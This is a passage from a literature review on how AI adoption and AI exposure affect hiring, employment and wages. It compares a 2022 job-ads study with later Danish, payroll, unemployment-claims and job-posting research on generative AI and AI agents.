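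By late 2025, employment at adopters was 11% below its expected path relative to non-adopters. The whole gap came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent workers, where employment was about 15% below that path because they hired less rather than laying people off. Large adopters stayed on their expected path but also shifted employment away from AI-exposed occupations. Across all adopters, employment was 25% below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7% below in others.

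National employment barely moved because the shrinking firms employ too few people. If such firms employed 5% of a country's workers (an invented figure) and their employment fell 15% below trend, total employment would drop by only 0.75%, even if nobody found work elsewhere. Bonin and colleagues found that employment fell in exposed industries, but they attribute only about a quarter of that fall to AI adoption. The rest occurred because those industries contained more firms that were shrinking anyway.

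*Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a set of slides from June 2026 with an earlier estimate of about 8%, suggests that the missing hires are "simply employed elsewhere". Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that Signe Krogstrup, one of the bank's governors, gave the same interpretation. This is an inference from the stable total, because nobody can identify the people a firm would have hired.

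In the Danish data, a large gap between firms existed alongside a nearly unchanged total, which makes the 2022 combination of results less puzzling. Average wages at Danish adopters did not change, but according to the slides, comparing firms cannot detect a fall in an occupation's pay if all employers compete for the same workers. A comparison between occupations could detect one, and the 2022 study found its negative American wage coefficient in that kind of comparison.

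The study has clear limits as an explanation of what happened in the United States in 2010–18. Danish firms were mostly adopting tools that write text and code, which did not exist in usable form then. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline, since a firm may adopt AI and slow its hiring as parts of one plan. Two years is also a short period from which to project a firm's growth to 2025, especially when those years included the recovery from the pandemic. The effect in Denmark is also confined to small firms, whereas the American regressions give the most weight to establishments that posted the most ads.

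## How has the study been cited, and do later studies agree?

Economists have cited the 2022 study as evidence that AI displaces workers inside companies, as evidence that it had no visible effect on the wider economy, and as a precedent for studying AI through job ads. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence of displacement and as a precedent, crediting it with documenting "reduced hiring in non-AI positions at more AI-exposed establishments". This description is accurate because it refers to exposure rather than adoption and to hiring rather than jobs. But it gives no dates and leaves out the aggregate result, and because most of the studies cited around it concern generative AI, a reader could easily assume that this one does too.

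Hampole and colleagues take up the aggregate half of the result, which they explain by growth at the firms that adopt AI.

A 2025 literature review cites the wrong article for the study's findings. In *AI and jobs*, which has the same name as the 2020 working paper, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) write that exposed firms recruited more AI staff while they "simultaneously reduced overall hiring". They attribute this to "Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022)", which in their reference list is an *Econometrica* article about automation and wage inequality. The hiring study is missing from the list.

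The phrase "overall hiring" is nearly accurate, because AI ads were so rare that total postings and non-AI postings move almost together, and Acemoglu and colleagues report lower total postings at exposed establishments. "Reduced" is less precise, since the estimates are relative, but the reviewers' use of it is understandable because the published abstract uses the same verb.

The reviewers' use of the finding is more questionable. They set it against Alekseeva and colleagues (2021), who found in US postings from 2010–19 that AI raised labor demand and wages, particularly for people with AI skills. The reviewers reconcile the two by suggesting that gains for AI specialists may come at the expense of other jobs, and they offer this "job displacement" as context for understanding generative AI. They don't mention in that passage that "Artificial Intelligence and Jobs" detected no effect on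 employment across occupations or industries. The omission is odd because they also conclude that the measurable effects of AI on jobs and wages remain limited.

The most consequential misreading of the study is to assume that establishments exposed to AI had adopted it, which the wording of the 2022 abstract encourages. The study found that exposed establishments reduced non-AI hiring, but evidence from the 2010s suggests that companies that invested in AI increased employment.

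### Companies that invested in AI grew faster

Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation*, studied publicly traded US companies over the same years, 2010 to 2018. They used résumés to measure the share of each company's employees who worked on AI, and built a second measure from Burning Glass job ads. Companies whose AI share rose by one standard deviation more than others' had roughly 20% more growth in both sales and employment over the eight years. The growth came mainly through new products, and the authors found little sign that output per worker rose.

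One explanation is that growing companies hire more of everyone, which is how Acemoglu and colleagues account for the positive link between AI hiring and other hiring in their data. But this can't be the full explanation if Babina and colleagues' causal test is sound. They used companies' earlier recruiting links with universities strong in AI research, much as Hampole and colleagues did later, and the growth result held up. The test would be misleading if those universities also supplied graduates who helped companies grow in other ways.

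A second explanation is that companies used AI for different purposes. A retailer might hire twenty data scientists to build a recommendation system, sell more as a result and take on warehouse staff, while an insurer might hire twenty to automate claims and then advertise for fewer clerks. Both companies would score the same on a measure of AI investment, but the insurer would have a higher exposure score because claims work contains tasks that AI can do. If the data contain more companies like the retailer than like the insurer, AI investment will be associated with growth on average, even though exposed workplaces hire less.

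In the 2022 estimates, exposure to AI explained so little of the variation in AI recruitment that the two could plausibly have opposite relationships with other hiring.

The results also depend on the unit of comparison. Babina and colleagues measured growth of the whole company, while the same-firm comparisons in the 2022 study remove company-wide growth by design. If an insurer expanded everywhere but expanded least in its AI-exposed claims offices, it would fit the findings of both studies.

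The two results are therefore compatible. The 2022 study is evidence about workplaces with many tasks that AI could do, so it is poor support for the claim that companies cut jobs when they adopt AI.

### Young workers on American payrolls

For generative AI, the best-known evidence of a decline comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, revised August 2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million employees a month between January 2021 and June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far large language models could do their tasks, then tracked employment by age.

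Among workers aged 22–25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came from less hiring rather than more departures, and base pay hardly changed.

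The payroll study neither cites nor tests the 2022 article. It counts employees rather than job ads and compares occupations rather than establishments. Still, the results are broadly similar, with slower hiring in exposed work and no widespread job losses. The payroll study also suggests how totals could hide an effect. Workers aged 22–25 make up less than a tenth of its sample, so a large fall in their employment barely changes an occupation's total. The government data that Acemoglu and colleagues used for 2010–18 would not have shown such a fall either, because it did not divide workers by age.

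As a robustness check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other exposure measures, including SML and a later Felten score. With each measure, employment of young workers fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed group. In the 2022 study, however, higher SML scores mostly went with slightly faster growth in non-AI hiring. SML was the more forward-looking score, so generative AI may now be able to do the work with high SML scores. Or SML may pick out office jobs, which did poorly in the years after 2022 for several reasons.

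The estimates depend heavily on whether they control for education. Without controls, young workers' employment grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed group. Controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points, with a standard error of 5. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that this control may remove part of the real effect, because AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. That is possible, but a general slump in the graduate job market would also make the gap shrink in this way.

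The decline is also much smaller in national data. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the ADP sample and 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The gap is similar in the two sources for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. It differs most for education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed occupations growing faster. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which accounts for some of the difference.

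### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, dispute that generative AI was the main cause. Their study first appeared in January 2026, and they revised it in October. They combined monthly unemployment insurance claims with employment figures from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker was claiming benefits, for each state and each of 22 broad occupation groups.

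Workers in exposed occupations usually have a lower risk of unemployment than others. That advantage began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release in November, and the risk in exposed occupations leveled off after the release instead of rising faster. The timing fits the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, which began in March 2022. The period after ChatGPT's release appeared to have a large effect, but that effect was no longer significant when Frank and colleagues allowed interest rates to affect exposed occupations differently from others.

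Unemployment claims miss many of the people in the payroll study, since graduates who have never held a job usually can't claim benefits. The authors therefore also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The graduating classes of 2021 and 2022 were underrepresented in first jobs highly exposed to AI before ChatGPT came out. They were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs generally, which suggests a broad problem for graduates rather than one specific to AI.

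Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the earlier weakness but give a good reason to doubt that it explains everything. In their data, exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, then fell back by November 2022 to about their 2018–19 position relative to other occupations. A correction should have stopped there, but for young workers the relative decline continued for more than three years, including a period in which interest rates fell. This is a strong argument against a simple post-pandemic correction, but a weaker one against lasting changes such as remote work or poorer schooling during the pandemic, although most of the gap remains after controlling for remote work.

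Frank and colleagues do not cite the 2022 study either, although it offers evidence both for and against one of their arguments. They consider whether an older kind of AI could have caused the early rise in unemployment risk, but reject the idea because they know of none that could have affected so many occupations. The 2022 study found that older AI was at least associated with slower hiring at workplaces with many office jobs. But it also found no detectable decline in employment across exposed occupations, which supports their conclusion.

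Their interest rate test also suggests a way to check the earlier results. The Federal Reserve raised rates between late 2015 and 2018, when non-AI hiring slowed at establishments exposed to AI. Comparing offices of the same firm would not remove the effect of higher rates if they reduce hiring of accountants more than hiring of cleaners.

### Job ads after ChatGPT

Of the later studies, Borri and colleagues' is the closest to the 2022 study in the outcome it measures. They study AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by running code, searching databases or using other software. They matched 34.8 million US job ads from Lightcast (formerly Burning Glass) to 1,784 publicly traded companies.

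They measured companies' exposure to AI agents using share prices rather than by scoring occupations. They obtained weekly data on agent use from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 AI models, and estimated how closely each company's share price moved with growth in that use, after allowing for the market as a whole. A company counts as highly exposed if its shares tend to do well in weeks when agent use grows quickly. This assumes that investors have some sense of which companies agents will affect. More exposed companies were later more likely to mention AI agents in official filings, although the probability rose by only 1.4 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure.

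One extra standard deviation of exposure was associated with 2.1% lower growth in job ads over the next six months and 3.2% over nine. Exposure had no significant relationship with job ads before the release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent, in September 2025. In the six months after it, ads grew by 4.7% less for each standard deviation of exposure. The slowdown was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Ads for workers who were expected to use AI tools hardly changed, while other ads grew by 5.2% less. This resembles the split between AI and non-AI vacancies in the 2022 study.

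These results agree with the 2022 study about the direction of the effect. But Borri and colleagues also found that occupation scores, including Webb's, had limited power to predict changes in a company's job ads, which casts doubt on how the 2022 study measured exposure. Their own measure is also imperfect, because each estimate relies on at most 26 weeks of share prices and investors may favor companies that were already planning to hire less. The analysis around the Claude Code release reduces the second concern, but only if nothing else affected exposed companies differently after September 2025.

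Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, question fixed occupation scores for another reason: the tasks in an occupation can change over time. They used a language model to identify the tasks in 9.4 million Lightcast ads from January 2021 to June 2025 and to judge which tasks generative AI could speed up. Accountant ads from 2021 and 2025 could therefore receive different scores. From the third quarter of 2023, average exposure fell relative to the starting period. Employers' shift toward less exposed jobs accounted for 52% of the fall, and changes in the tasks within similar jobs accounted for 39%. The rest came from the interaction between the two.

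If researchers repeat the 2022 method with newer data, a fixed exposure score would miss the changes within jobs. The 2022 study could detect such changes only through its separate analysis of skills. But Wang and colleagues don't show that AI caused the changes they describe, and average exposure in their data had already peaked in early 2022, about when Frank and colleagues see the job market turn.

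Job ads may also have become a poorer guide to hiring since the 2010s, when they took more effort to write. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post more ads, with less intention of filling them.

### Adopters of generative AI

Exposure to generative AI is still different from adoption. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) study adoption using 1.25 billion job ads and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. Like Acemoglu and colleagues, they infer adoption from job ads, in this case ads for work that involves generative AI. They then compare foreign affiliates of adopting companies with similar affiliates of other companies. A foreign affiliate has less influence over its parent's decision to adopt AI, so its own prospects are less likely to have driven that decision.

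After adoption, junior workers became a smaller share of the affiliates' workforce, mainly because senior employment grew. If an office with 40 junior and 60 senior employees adds ten senior ones, the junior share falls from 40% to about 36% even though no junior jobs are lost. The study also finds suggestive evidence of modest growth in total employment. Its model separates a company-wide productivity effect from changes in the tasks each type of worker does, similar to the 2022 article's distinction between productivity and displacement. The results qualify the 2022 article in much the same way as those of Babina and colleagues, because adopters seem to grow while their mix of workers changes.

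Other evidence on AI adopters is mixed. Frank and colleagues cite a Federal Reserve analysis from March 2026 that found no reduction in hiring where AI adoption was highest. They also cite Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025), who found that junior employment fell at companies that advertised for people to integrate generative AI, relative to other firms. In Denmark, adoption was associated with slower employment growth only at smaller firms.
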